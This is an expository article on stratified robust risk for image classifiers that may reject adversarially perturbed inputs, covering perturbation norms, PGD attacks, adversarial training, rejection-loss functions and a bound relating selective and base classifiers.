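# Stratified robust risk for classifiers that may reject large perturbations

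## Adversarial perturbations and the option to reject

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a photograph to "cat" or "truck". Some classifiers have a reject option, which lets them return no class, usually so that a person can decide instead. Stratified robust risk measures how often an adversary can make such a classifier fail by altering its inputs. A wrong answer counts as a failure for any alteration up to a fixed size limit, but a rejection counts only if the alteration was slight. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) introduced the measure under the name "robust error with rejection". The measure draws on research into classifiers that withstand tampering and on much older research into classifiers that may decline to answer.

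### Perturbations, norms and the budget

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an adversary makes to an input so that a classifier gets it wrong. The altered image usually looks the same to a person as the original. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) tested a WideResNet-28-10, a common image network with 28 layers, on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes that much of this research uses. The network classified 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 0% when an adversary perturbed the images within the usual size limit.

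Limiting the size of a perturbation requires a way to measure it. A CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values each). Each number runs from 0 to 255 in the image file, and researchers usually rescale it to lie between 0 and 1. The l∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change it makes to any single number. The l2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The budget, ε, is the largest perturbation the adversary may apply, measured in the researcher's chosen norm.

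The most common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the l∞ norm. The adversary may change all 3,072 colour values in an image at once, each by up to 8 of its 255 steps. A common l2 budget is 0.5, which the adversary could use to move one colour value by half its range or every value by a little over two steps. Both norms are imperfect measures of what a person would notice.

### Robust error and how attacks estimate it

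Robust error is the share of inputs for which some perturbation within the budget produces anything but the correct class. For a classifier f and an input x whose correct class is y,

R_ε(f) = E[ max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of 1{f(x′) ≠ y} ].

The term 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 when it does not. Because of the maximum, x counts as an error if any point x′ in its neighbourhood meets the condition. E is the average over inputs. Each input belongs to its own neighbourhood, so robust error is never lower than the error on clean (unaltered) inputs. Robust accuracy is one minus robust error.

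Researchers measure robust accuracy by running attacks and counting the images on which the attacks fail, because nobody can check every point of a neighbourhood in 3,072 dimensions. A better attack might have succeeded on some of those images, so, as Salvatore and colleagues point out, the measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value.

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random point within the budget and computes the gradient of the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct class. The gradient gives, for each colour value, the direction of change that raises the loss. The attack moves every value one small step η in that direction, pulls back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original, and repeats:

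x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + η · sign(∇L(x_t, y)) ),

where Π stands for the pulling back. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for PGD as the strongest attack that uses only gradients. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. This is decent evidence that PGD seldom misses a much worse point that a gradient search could reach. It doesn't rule out isolated bad points elsewhere, as they acknowledge.

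An attack that takes more steps can search better and so lower the measured accuracy of the same network. One CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks was 56.1% accurate against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. To make results comparable, RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, scores them with AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that has no settings to tune.

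### Training against attacks

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. For each batch of training images, the program runs PGD against the network as it currently stands, then adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. In the notation of Mądry and colleagues, it looks for weights θ that minimise the average of the largest loss that any allowed perturbation δ can cause:

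min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation per iteration as ordinary training, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The hardened network above, which kept 45.8% of its answers under twenty steps of PGD, was right on 87.3% of clean images.

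TRADES is a variant that lets the developer set how much weight stability gets. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from the fact that robust error is a sum. One part is the error on clean inputs. The rest, which they call boundary error, is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for a perturbation within the budget to carry them across. The TRADES loss has a term for each part:

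L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x′)).

The left-hand term is the usual penalty for wrong answers on clean images. The term with the maximum compares the network's output on the perturbed image with its output on the clean image. It doesn't use the correct label, so it penalises instability whether or not the prediction is correct. With the weight 1/λ set to 1, Zhang and colleagues got 88.64% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 49.14% under a twenty-step PGD attack. Raising the weight to 6 lowered clean accuracy to 84.92% and raised accuracy under attack to 56.61%.

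Those figures are out of date, and so is the ceiling that papers on rejection used to quote. In 2023, Chen and colleagues wrote that the best adversarially trained networks struggled to exceed 67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. In July 2026, the record on RobustBench at the l∞ budget of 8/255 was 75.28%, from a network with 93.6% clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the mean over the 98 networks in that category was 53.44%, and the best undefended classifier reached 99.5% on clean images.

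*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) holds the record. It adds an operation to the previous leader, which scored 73.71%, that flattens small fluctuations in the network's internal signals and requires no retraining. The same operation raised the record in the l2 norm to 87.28%. Smaller networks have now reached the old ceiling. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), a WideResNet-28-10 reaches 67.86% under AutoAttack and 93.17% on clean images. The same architecture scored 0% with ordinary training.

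Training alone probably won't close the rest of the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated from many training runs that robust accuracy at this perturbation budget levels off near 90%, and that reaching that level with 2024 methods would take about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 high-end chips. In their small human study, people also classified only about 90% of the attacked images correctly. The attack had changed roughly a tenth of the images so much that the original label no longer fit, including a picture of a horse that no longer looked like one. When no class is clearly right, rejecting the image seems better than choosing a label.

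The record network's results also suggest how much a reject option could gain. The gap between its clean and robust accuracy is about 18 percentage points. The network classifies these images correctly when they are clean but not when they are perturbed, so rejecting the damaging versions would replace wrong answers with rejections. Rejection helps less with the 6.4% of images that the network gets wrong even when clean, because failing to classify an unperturbed input is still a failure.

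### Rejecting when an error is likely enough

The theory of the reject option is much older than adversarial training. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) traces it to two papers by C. K. Chow, from 1957 and 1970. Suppose that a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer a loss of 0, and a rejection a loss of c, where c is between 0 and 1. If the most probable class has probability p, then answering has an expected loss of 1 − p. Chow's rule is to reject when this exceeds c, which means p is below 1 − c. If c is 0.1, the classifier should answer only when it has at least a 90% chance of being right, and if c is 0.5, it should answer whenever it has at least a 50% chance. With ten classes, the most probable one always has a probability of at least 0.1, so the rule never rejects once c reaches 0.9.

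A selective classifier returns either a class or a rejection, written ⊥. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a predictor, which picks the class, combined with a rejector, which determines whether the prediction is accepted. The simplest rejector is a confidence threshold: the classifier returns ⊥ if the probability the network assigns to its predicted class is below the threshold.

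Coverage is the share of inputs that the classifier accepts. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if confidence is informative, also lowers the error rate among accepted inputs. Suppose a network makes 60 errors on 1,000 images, and a threshold rejects 100 of them, including 40 of the errors. Coverage is then 90%, and the error rate on accepted images falls from 6% to 2.2%, but the threshold also rejects 60 images that the network classified correctly. If an error counts as a loss of 1 and a rejection as a loss of c, as in Chow's rule, the total loss changes from 60 to 20 + 100c. The threshold therefore reduces the total loss only if c is less than 0.4.

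Chow's rule is optimal when p is the real probability of being right. A network's confidence only estimates that probability, and the estimate can be very poor under attack. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity rejection, for inputs in regions where the predictor is unreliable, from novelty rejection, for inputs unlike anything in the training data, and they list adversarial examples among the reasons for novelty rejection. But a confidence threshold won't necessarily reject adversarial examples. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it by gradient steps until a network gave more than 90% probability to a chosen class. This worked for any class, and the images still looked like noise to a person.

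A confidence threshold can also reject too many correct answers. Adversarially trained networks tend to have a confidence of only 60–70% on CIFAR-10 images that they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often give 95% or more. A rejection cost of 0.1 leads to a threshold of 0.9, which would reject a large part of a robust network's correct answers.

### Scoring a rejection under attack

Chow's setting has no adversary. An adversary who can choose the perturbation can aim for a rejection as well as a wrong answer, so the definition of a score must specify whether a rejection counts as a success for the adversary. Two conventions for this existed before the stratified risk.

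One way to score rejections is to keep the definition of robust error unchanged. Since ⊥ is never the correct class, every rejection within the budget counts as an error. A reject option cannot help under this convention, because replacing each ⊥ with any guess leaves the error the same or lowers it.

The other convention makes rejection free as soon as the input is perturbed. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, defines what he calls robust risk with detection, and Chen and colleagues call robust error with detection:

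E[ 1{f(x) ≠ y} ∨ max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of 1{f(x′) is neither y nor ⊥} ],

where ∨ takes the larger of the two values. An input counts as an error if the classifier fails to give the correct class for the clean version, or if some perturbation within the budget leads it to accept a wrong class. The condition on the clean version is there, Tramèr explains, to exclude a useless detector that rejects everything. It excludes rather little else. Imagine a classifier that answers correctly on each exact test image and rejects every other point around it. Its robust error with detection is zero, even though changing one colour value by one step is enough to silence it.

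Chen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose sign reader rejects a perturbed "speed limit 60" sign. The car may not know how to react, and a person has to step in and adjust the speed. Suppose an adversary changes the image by only 1/255, which a decent network could still read correctly, and the reader rejects it. The driver has to take over, and the adversary can force the same thing at later signs. Robust error with detection doesn't count any of these rejections as errors. Now suppose the adversary uses the full budget of 8/255, and the reader would read the sign as 100 if it had to answer. Handing over to the driver is a nuisance, while speeding up could kill someone. Plain robust error counts each as one error, so a developer who selects sign readers by that score has no reason to prefer the one that hands over.

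The loophole in allowing rejection without penalty also appears in trained classifiers. CCAT, a method that David Stutz and colleagues published in 2020, trains a network to have low confidence on perturbed inputs and then applies a confidence threshold. Chen and colleagues tested it on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, with l∞ perturbations of up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. CCAT rejected 1.82% of clean images, and its robust accuracy with detection was 75.50%. But for 99.30% of the test images, it rejected some perturbation no larger than 0.02, a twentieth of the maximum. If rejecting perturbations within 0.02 counts as an error and all larger ones may still be rejected without penalty, CCAT's robust accuracy is at most 0.70%.

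## Choosing the two radii and the cost of a rejection

Stratified robust risk is a compromise between counting every rejection as an error and counting only rejections of clean inputs: beyond a set distance, rejections stop counting. This distance, the inner radius, is a fraction α of the budget ε, with α between 0 and 1. For a selective classifier f and an input x whose correct class is y, Chen and colleagues define the risk at α as

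R_ε(f, α) = E[ max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ αε of 1{f(x′) ≠ y} ∨ max over ‖x″ − x‖ ≤ ε of 1{f(x″) is neither y nor ⊥} ].

The left-hand term is 1 if the classifier rejects or misclassifies any point within the inner radius. The right-hand term is 1 if the classifier accepts and misclassifies any point within the whole budget. An input counts as an error if the adversary can cause either failure, and the risk is the share of such inputs.

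For the sign reader with a budget of 8/255 and α = 0.25, the inner radius is 2/255. It must read a "speed limit 60" sign as 60 after any change of up to two steps per colour value. For larger changes, up to eight steps, it may read 60 or hand over to the driver. Reading 100 is an error after any change of up to eight steps. Changes of more than eight steps do not affect the risk.

### The two ends of the curve

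When α = 1, the two radii are equal. The left-hand term then covers every failure that the right-hand term covers, plus rejections, so the risk is ordinary robust error. When α = 0, the only point within the inner radius is x, so the left-hand term becomes 1{f(x) ≠ y} and the risk is robust error with detection.

A classifier that never rejects has the same risk at every α, equal to its robust error. Without rejections, the left-hand term is 1 only when the classifier predicts a wrong class, and in that case the right-hand term is also 1. A classifier that rejects everything has risk 1 at every α.

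Chen and colleagues prove that an equivalent definition separates the two kinds of failure completely:

R_ε(f, α) = E[ max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ αε of 1{f(x′) = ⊥} ∨ max over ‖x″ − x‖ ≤ ε of 1{f(x″) is neither y nor ⊥} ].

This holds because any output other than y is either a rejection or a wrong class. A wrong class within αε is also a wrong class within ε, so the right-hand term already counts it and the left-hand term needs to include only rejections.

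In this form α appears only in the term for rejections. Raising α can add errors but can't remove any, so the risk never falls as α goes from 0, where it equals robust error with detection, to 1, where it equals robust error. If the risk rises from 0.40 at α = 0.5 to 0.48 at α = 0.7, then for 8% of inputs the nearest rejected point lies between 50% and 70% of the budget away, and the adversary can't make the classifier accept and misclassify them anywhere within the budget.

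The robustness curve is one minus the risk, plotted for α from 0 to 1. If a classifier labels small perturbations correctly and rejects only large ones, its curve stays level until α is close to 1, then drops. CCAT rejects tiny perturbations of nearly every MNIST image, so its curve drops sharply near α = 0.

### Rejection loss and total robust loss

A single α draws a sharp line. With an inner radius of 2/255, a rejection two steps away is as bad as a wrong answer and a rejection three steps away is free. Chen and colleagues allow a more gradual change by means of a rejection loss, a function ℓ(r) that gives the cost, from 0 to 1, of rejecting an input at distance r from the original. They use two families. The step loss keeps the sharp line:

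ℓ(r) = 1 if r ≤ α₀ε, and 0 otherwise.

The ramp loss declines over the whole budget:

ℓ(r) = (1 − r/ε)^t.

With t = 1, the decline is linear, and the cost of rejecting an input at half the budget is 0.5. That cost falls to 0.25 with t = 2, the squared ramp, and to about 0.06 with t = 4.

The total robust loss is the expected worst loss that an adversary can cause by either route:

L_ε(f; ℓ) = E[ max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of ( 1{f(x′) is neither y nor ⊥} ∨ 1{f(x′) = ⊥} · ℓ(‖x′ − x‖) ) ].

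For each input, the adversary chooses the perturbation with the highest loss. An accepted mistake has a loss of 1, and no rejection has a higher loss, so the adversary chooses an accepted mistake wherever one exists. Otherwise it looks for a rejected perturbation as close to the original input as possible, since the closest one has the highest loss. If a classifier never rejects, its total robust loss equals its robust error, whatever ℓ is.

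The stratified setting requires that the rejection loss ℓ never increases with distance. Chen and colleagues argue that rejecting slightly perturbed inputs is wasteful because a classifier could often get them right, while a heavily perturbed input may be so hard that rejection is the best option left. This is a somewhat unusual way to define the loss, because it reflects how reasonable it was to expect an answer more than how much the rejection inconveniences the person who has to deal with it. A driver who has to take over is equally inconvenienced whether the image changed by one step or by eight.

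### Why the total loss is an average of the risk

Total robust loss depends on ℓ, so it might seem that each new rejection loss requires a new round of attacks. It doesn't, because the stratified risk at all values of α already contains the necessary information. Write s(α) for the risk at α. Chen and colleagues show that

L_ε(f; ℓ) = −∫ from 0 to 1 of s(α) dℓ(αε).

To see why, we can look at one input that the adversary can get rejected but can't turn into an accepted mistake. If the nearest rejected point is at distance aε, the input adds ℓ(aε) to the total loss. Since ℓ(ε) = 0, ℓ(aε) equals the total drop in ℓ(αε) as α goes from a to 1. These are also the values of α at which the input counts as an error in s(α), so its loss is the drop in ℓ added up over every α at which it is an error.

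The same rule works for the other inputs. An input that the adversary can turn into an accepted mistake is an error at every α, so it contributes the entire fall of ℓ from 1 to 0, which is 1. An input that the adversary can't harm is never an error and contributes 0. Averaging over all inputs turns "is an error at α" into s(α), which gives the formula. The minus sign appears because ℓ decreases. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the total robust loss is a weighted average of the risk, with each α weighted by how fast the rejection loss is falling there.

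A step loss does all its falling at α₀, so its total robust loss is the single value s(α₀). A linear ramp falls at a constant rate, so its total robust loss is the plain area under the risk. For a general ramp with t of at least 1,

L_ε(f; ℓ) = t ∫ from 0 to 1 of s(α)(1 − α)^(t−1) dα.

The linear ramp puts half of its weight on values of α below 0.5, the squared ramp three quarters, and the fourth-power ramp almost 94%.

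A rejection loss can also be viewed as a probability distribution over α, with the total robust loss as the expected risk when α is drawn from it. Ordinary selective classification has a close parallel in the risk–coverage curve, which plots the error rate on accepted inputs against coverage. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets the area under this curve as the expected quality of the classifier when the target coverage is chosen uniformly at random. The linear ramp likewise corresponds to choosing α uniformly at random.

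The formula requires a loss that never increases, because the argument assumes that the nearest rejection is the worst one. The loss must also be differentiable almost everywhere, apart from jumps such as the step's, and it must start at ℓ(0) = 1 and end at ℓ(ε) = 0 so that its total decrease is 1. A step at α₀ = 1 breaks the condition that ℓ(ε) = 0, because rejecting at the edge of the budget still incurs a loss of 1. This loss never decreases between α = 0 and α = 1, so the formula would give a total of zero for any classifier.

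Chen and colleagues have a more general formula for such cases, which assumes only that ℓ never increases and that s is continuous from the right:

L_ε(f; ℓ) = s(0) + (ℓ(0) − 1)·p + ∫ from 0 to 1 of ℓ(αε) ds(α).

Here p is the share of inputs that the classifier rejects when clean and that the adversary can't turn into accepted mistakes. For a step at α₀ = 1, ℓ is 1 throughout, so the middle term is zero and the total is s(0) + s(1) − s(0) = s(1), the ordinary robust error. When rejecting a clean input is penalized less than a mistake, the middle term matters, and the developer has to measure p as well as the curve.

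### Two curves compared

The choice of loss can determine which of two classifiers looks better. Suppose a selective classifier has a risk of 0.40 for α up to 0.5, and the risk then rises linearly to 0.60 at α = 1. A second classifier never rejects and has a constant risk of 0.45.

Under the linear ramp, the first classifier's total loss is the area under its risk curve. The left half contributes 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20, and the right half, with an average height of 0.50, contributes 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.25. The total is 0.45, an exact tie.

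Out of 1,000 images, the adversary can cause a full loss on 400 with the selective classifier and on 450 with the other. It can also make the selective classifier reject another 200, at distances spread evenly between half the budget and all of it. Under the linear ramp, these rejections add an average loss of 0.25 each, or 50 in total, so the two classifiers tie at 0.45. Under the squared ramp, they add only about 0.083 each, or roughly 17 in total, and the selective classifier has the lower risk, 0.417 against 0.45. If every rejection within the budget counts as much as a mistake, the selective classifier has the higher risk, 0.60 against 0.45.

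| Rejection loss | Selective classifier | Never-rejecting classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Step at any α₀ up to 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.450 |
| Ramp with t = 3 | 0.406 | 0.450 |
| Squared ramp (t = 2) | 0.417 | 0.450 |
| Linear ramp (t = 1) | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| Step at α₀ = 1 | 0.600 | 0.450 |

The two risk lines cross at α = 0.625, which is an inner radius of 5/255 when the budget is 8/255. A developer who needs answers only for perturbations smaller than 5/255 should prefer the selective classifier, and one who needs them for larger perturbations should prefer the classifier that never rejects.

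Chen and colleagues' MNIST results show a reversal of this kind. They trained a network adversarially with perturbations of up to 0.3 and scored it with and without consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), which rejects an input when a search close to it finds a different prediction. Without a reject option, the network's risk was 0.153 at every α. With CPR, its total robust loss was 0.295 under the linear ramp, nearly twice as high, but 0.133 under the squared ramp, 0.059 under the fourth-power ramp, and 0.043 under a step at α₀ = 0.2. At α = 1, one of their attacks left only 12.3% of the images unharmed, so the risk with CPR was at least 0.877. The effect of CPR therefore ranges from cutting the loss by more than two thirds to multiplying it by more than five, depending on how large a perturbation can be before its rejection is no longer penalized.

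### Choosing a budget, an inner radius and a loss

The budget comes first, because α is a fraction of it. It should cover the perturbations an adversary could plausibly apply, but not changes that make the original label wrong. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) argue that whether a perturbation is small depends on the dataset, and they complain that the usual thresholds are given without reasons. Of 22 papers on robustness at three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for only one threshold.

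If α stays fixed, changing the budget also changes the inner radius. With α = 0.25, the classifier must answer on perturbations up to 2/255 when the budget is 8/255, and up to 4/255 when the budget is 16/255. Chen and colleagues test their classifiers at both budgets, so the same α refers to different perturbations on the two sets of curves. A developer who knows that the classifier must cope with perturbations of 2/255 should fix that radius and calculate α from it.

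The inner radius should be the largest change for which a rejection would be unacceptable to whoever relies on the system. For the sign reader, this might be the largest change that an adversary could apply repeatedly without anyone noticing. The radius shouldn't be the distance at which the current network starts to fail, because a worse network would then face a looser requirement and comparisons between networks would mean little.

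CIFAR-10 files store colour values in steps of 1/255, so if the adversary has to submit an ordinary image file, no perturbation fits within an l∞ radius smaller than that. At a budget of 8/255, every α below 0.125 is then equivalent to α = 0. Three of the values at which Chen and colleagues measured the risk (0.01, 0.05 and 0.1) fall below this limit on CIFAR-10. The measurements are still meaningful because their attacks could change colour values by fractions of a step, but a developer who accepts only standard files would learn more from α = 0.125, 0.25 and 0.375.

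A step loss suits an application with a definite requirement, such as a contract under which the system must answer after any change of up to two steps. A ramp loss is better when rejections become gradually more excusable as the perturbation grows. A single judgment is enough to set the ramp's exponent t. For example, if rejecting an image perturbed by half the budget is a quarter as bad as a wrong answer, then t = 2.

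*Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification* (Shah, Chaudhari and Manwani, 2024) instead gives a rejection the same penalty d at any distance, for two-class classifiers and d between 0 and 0.5. Its loss is 1 − d times an indicator that the adversary can cause an accepted mistake, plus d times an indicator that the adversary can cause either a mistake or a rejection. The loss on an input is therefore 1 if the adversary can cause an accepted mistake, d if the adversary can only get the input rejected, and 0 otherwise. A constant penalty describes the driver's inconvenience better than a ramp does.

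It can also reward rejecting everything or nothing when the adversary is strong. Kato, Cui and Fukuhara (2020), in *ATRO*, point out that for two classes there is no incentive to reject at a cost of 1/2 or more, and that at zero cost a classifier can reject everything. The numerical example above shows that the problem can extend to every cost in between. Suppose that its selective classifier rejects no clean inputs. At a constant cost d, that classifier's total loss is 0.40 + 0.20d, compared with 0.45 for the classifier that never rejects and d for a useless system that rejects everything. The useless system has the lowest loss when d is below 0.45, and the never-rejecting classifier does when d is above 0.45, so the selective classifier is never the best of the three.

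A rejection loss with ℓ(0) = 1 prevents this, because a system that rejects everything then has a loss of 1. But it relies on the strong assumption that refusing a clean input is as bad as misclassifying it, which is clearly too harsh for a car. If the developer lowers ℓ(0) to 0.1, however, the system that rejects everything scores 0.1, far better than either real classifier. This happens because total robust loss is calculated as if every input were attacked. If attacks are rare, a system that refuses all clean images is worthless, and the developer needs to look at clean performance separately. Keeping ℓ(0) at 1 is probably the better default for comparing classifiers, as long as nobody treats the result as an estimate of real-world losses.

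### Reporting the whole curve

Often the developer doesn't know what loss to assign to a rejection, or several users of the same classifier would assign different losses. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the risk at every α, since a user can then calculate the total loss for any rejection loss that meets the conditions. If one classifier's risk is lower at every α, it's better under all of these losses, so users don't need to agree on one. If the curves cross, each classifier has the lower risk on one side of the crossing point, and the choice depends on which side matters more under the user's rejection loss.

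Risse and colleagues make a similar argument for classifiers without a reject option. Their "robustness curve" is a different curve, which plots robust error against the budget ε. Among the CIFAR-10 networks they compared, the ranking depended on the budget. At 1/255, an adversarially trained network had an error of 0.38, against 0.43 for a network trained with a robust loss. The order was reversed at 4/255 (0.68 against 0.57), and the gap was wider at 8/255 (0.92 against 0.73). They also warn that training can push decision boundaries to just beyond the chosen threshold, which lowers the measured error without making the classifier more robust in general. A single published α₀ would encourage the same behaviour. A classifier could answer correctly up to the inner radius and reject everything immediately outside it, and only the rest of the curve would reveal this.

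An average can also hide failures on many inputs. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) examined a popular score for classifiers that guarantee a prediction can't change within some radius of the input. The score averages these radii over the test set. On a balanced two-class problem, they calculated that a classifier that always gives the same answer could score 0.913, while one whose underlying network was 90% accurate under noise on every input scored 0.909. The constant classifier's very large radii on half the inputs made up for its total failure on the other half.

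The area under the stratified risk can't go wrong in that way, because no input contributes more than 1. But reporting only the area can still hide important differences, such as the one between the two classifiers tied at 0.45. The adversary can cause 50 more accepted mistakes per 1,000 images with one of them, and can make the other reject 200 images.

The accuracy of a curve also depends on which values of α are measured. Chen and colleagues ran their attacks at ten values, from 0 to 0.5 and then at 1, and joined the results with straight lines. Half the weight of the linear ramp lies between 0.5 and 1, where they have no measurements. The risk can't fall as α grows, so its true values there must lie between those at 0.5 and 1, but on MNIST with CPR the risk at 1 is very high. A sudden rise just after 0.5 would make the true linear-ramp loss higher than the reported 0.295, and a rise just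 before 1 would make it lower. Only a sixteenth of the fourth-power ramp's weight lies in this range, so the loss for that ramp depends much less on the missing values. Anyone who cares about rejections at large distances should add a few values of α between 0.5 and 1.

### What distance leaves out

The rejection loss depends on how far the adversary moved an input but not on the input itself. Handing over to the driver at a busy junction may be much worse than doing so in an empty car park, even if both images changed by the same amount. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest, as future work, a loss ℓ(r, x) that also depends on the input. Research on systems that defer to experts already uses such costs. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) notes that the cost of deferring can be the expert's own classification error,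 which is higher on inputs that the expert finds difficult.

The definition of total robust loss would still make sense if the rejection loss depended on the input, as ℓ(r, x), but the averaging formula would no longer work on a single curve. The risk at α pools all inputs before any loss is applied, so it can't show whether the rejections fell on inputs with a high rejection loss. A partial remedy is to sort the test inputs into groups with similar rejection losses, such as junctions and car parks, measure a curve for each group, apply that group's loss, and then average the results by group size. Accepted mistakes are also all treated alike, so reading 60 as 50 has the same loss of 1 as reading 60 as 100.

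A deployed system also receives only the perturbed image, so it can't measure the distance from the original or follow a rule such as "reject if the change exceeds 2/255". The same image might be one step from one original and seven steps from another, and the cost of rejecting it depends on which one the adversary started from. The two radii are therefore tools for testing, where the clean images are available. The rejector has to rely on something it can compute from the image it receives, such as its confidence or whether its prediction stays the same for nearby images.

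For the same reason, nobody can calculate the stratified risk or the total robust loss from the logs of a running system. Coverage is easier, since it requires only a count of rejections. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) aim for the lowest error among accepted inputs under attack while keeping coverage under attack above a chosen level. They score classifiers with a measure from *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024), which averages the rate of accepted mistakes over all rejection thresholds. But neither coverage nor this measure accounts for how small a perturbation can cause a rejection. Two classifiers can have the same coverage under a full-budget attack even if one of them also rejects images changed by a single step.

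## Working out in advance whether rejecting can help

A classifier's decision boundary separates inputs that it assigns to different classes. An image's distance from this boundary depends only on the image and the classifier, so a rejector can use it without knowing what the adversary changed. To turn a right answer into a wrong one, an adversary has to push the input across the boundary, and a limit on the size of the perturbation often keeps the input from going far past it. A classifier that rejects everything near the boundary will therefore reject many successful attacks, but also some inputs that it would have classified correctly.

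To work out how these two effects balance, Chen and colleagues bound the stratified risk by the ordinary robust error of the base classifier, which is the classifier the developer starts from, without a reject option. A developer can therefore attack the base classifier to estimate the gain from rejection before building any rejector.

### Rejecting a band around the boundary

Let f* be the base classifier, and let δ be a number between 0 and 1 that sets the width of the rejected band as a fraction of the budget. The selective classifier is

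f_δ(x) = ⊥ if f*(z) ≠ f*(x) for some z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ δε, and f_δ(x) = f*(x) otherwise.

It rejects every input within δε of the decision boundary, on either side, and otherwise gives the same answer as f*.

Suppose the budget is 8/255 and δ is 0.25, so the band extends 2/255 from the boundary. Take an image that f* classifies correctly and that lies 7/255 from the boundary. Without a reject option, the adversary can push it across the boundary, so it counts as an error at every α. With the band, f_δ still classifies the image correctly after any change of less than 5/255, because the image stays more than 2/255 from the boundary. A change of 8/255 can carry it only about 1/255 past the boundary, where f_δ rejects it. The image now counts as an error only if the inner radius is 5/255 or more.

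An image 9/255 from the boundary fares worse with the band, because the adversary could never make f* misclassify it but can now get it rejected with a change of 7/255. Whether the band helps overall depends on how many images are at each distance from the boundary and on the loss assigned to rejecting such large perturbations.

### The bound and its proof

For every α between 0 and 1, the selective classifier satisfies

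R_ε(f_δ, α) ≤ R_ε′(f*), where ε′ = max{(α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε}.

The right-hand side is the robust error of the base classifier at a budget of ε′ instead of ε. To prove the inequality, it is enough to show that every input x with correct class y that counts as an error for f_δ on the left also counts as an error for f* on the right. An input x counts as an error on the left if f_δ rejects some point within αε of x, or accepts and misclassifies some point within ε of x.

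Suppose f_δ rejects some point x′ within αε of x. By construction, f* assigns some point z within δε of x′ a different class from x′. The two classes can't both equal y, so f* misclassifies at least one of the two points. Since z is at most αε + δε from x, f* makes a mistake within (α + δ)ε of x.

Now suppose f_δ accepts some point x″ within ε of x and gives it a wrong class c. Because f_δ accepts x″, f* must give class c to every point within δε of it. Start at x″ and go a fraction δ of the way back towards x, to the point

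z = δx + (1 − δ)x″.

This point is at most δε from x″, so f* gives it class c. It is also at most (1 − δ)ε from x, so f* makes a mistake within that distance of x.

In both cases f* makes a mistake within the larger of the two radii, which is ε′. Averaging over all inputs gives the bound.

Chen and colleagues state the theorem for two classes, but the proof works for any number, so the bound also holds for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The argument about rejections uses only the fact that two different classes can't both be correct, and the argument about accepted mistakes uses only the fact that c isn't y. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) had already analysed the same band for any number of classes in *Playing it Safe*. They proved that the rejecting classifier's error on clean inputs, counting rejections as errors, equals the base classifier's robust error at δε, and that the share of inputs with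 an accepted mistake within ε is at most the base classifier's robust error at (1 − δ)ε.

The proof needs a point z between x and x″, which a norm provides. Tramèr states a related theorem for an arbitrary metric, meaning any reasonable measure of distance, but his proof also needs a point halfway between two others, which not every metric guarantees. For example, a space may contain only two points, a distance ε apart, with the base classifier right on the clean input and wrong on the other point. The classifier is perfectly robust at ε/2 because no other point is that close. For the same reason, a band of width ε/2 rejects nothing, so the adversary can move from the clean input to the other point. Image classifiers avoid this problem because even if the adversary can change colour values only in whole steps, a change of eight steps can be split into three and five.

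### The best width for a given inner radius

A wider band catches accepted mistakes that lie further beyond the boundary, which lowers (1 − δ)ε. It also brings the rejected region closer to clean inputs, which raises (α + δ)ε. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. Setting α + δ = 1 − δ gives

δ = (1 − α)/2 and ε′ = (1 + α)ε/2.

With a budget of 8/255 and α = 0.25, the best band is 3/255 wide, and the base classifier needs to be robust only at 5/255. At α = 0, where only rejections of clean inputs count as errors, the required radius is half the budget. At α = 1, every rejection counts as an error, so the best band has zero width and rejecting gains nothing.

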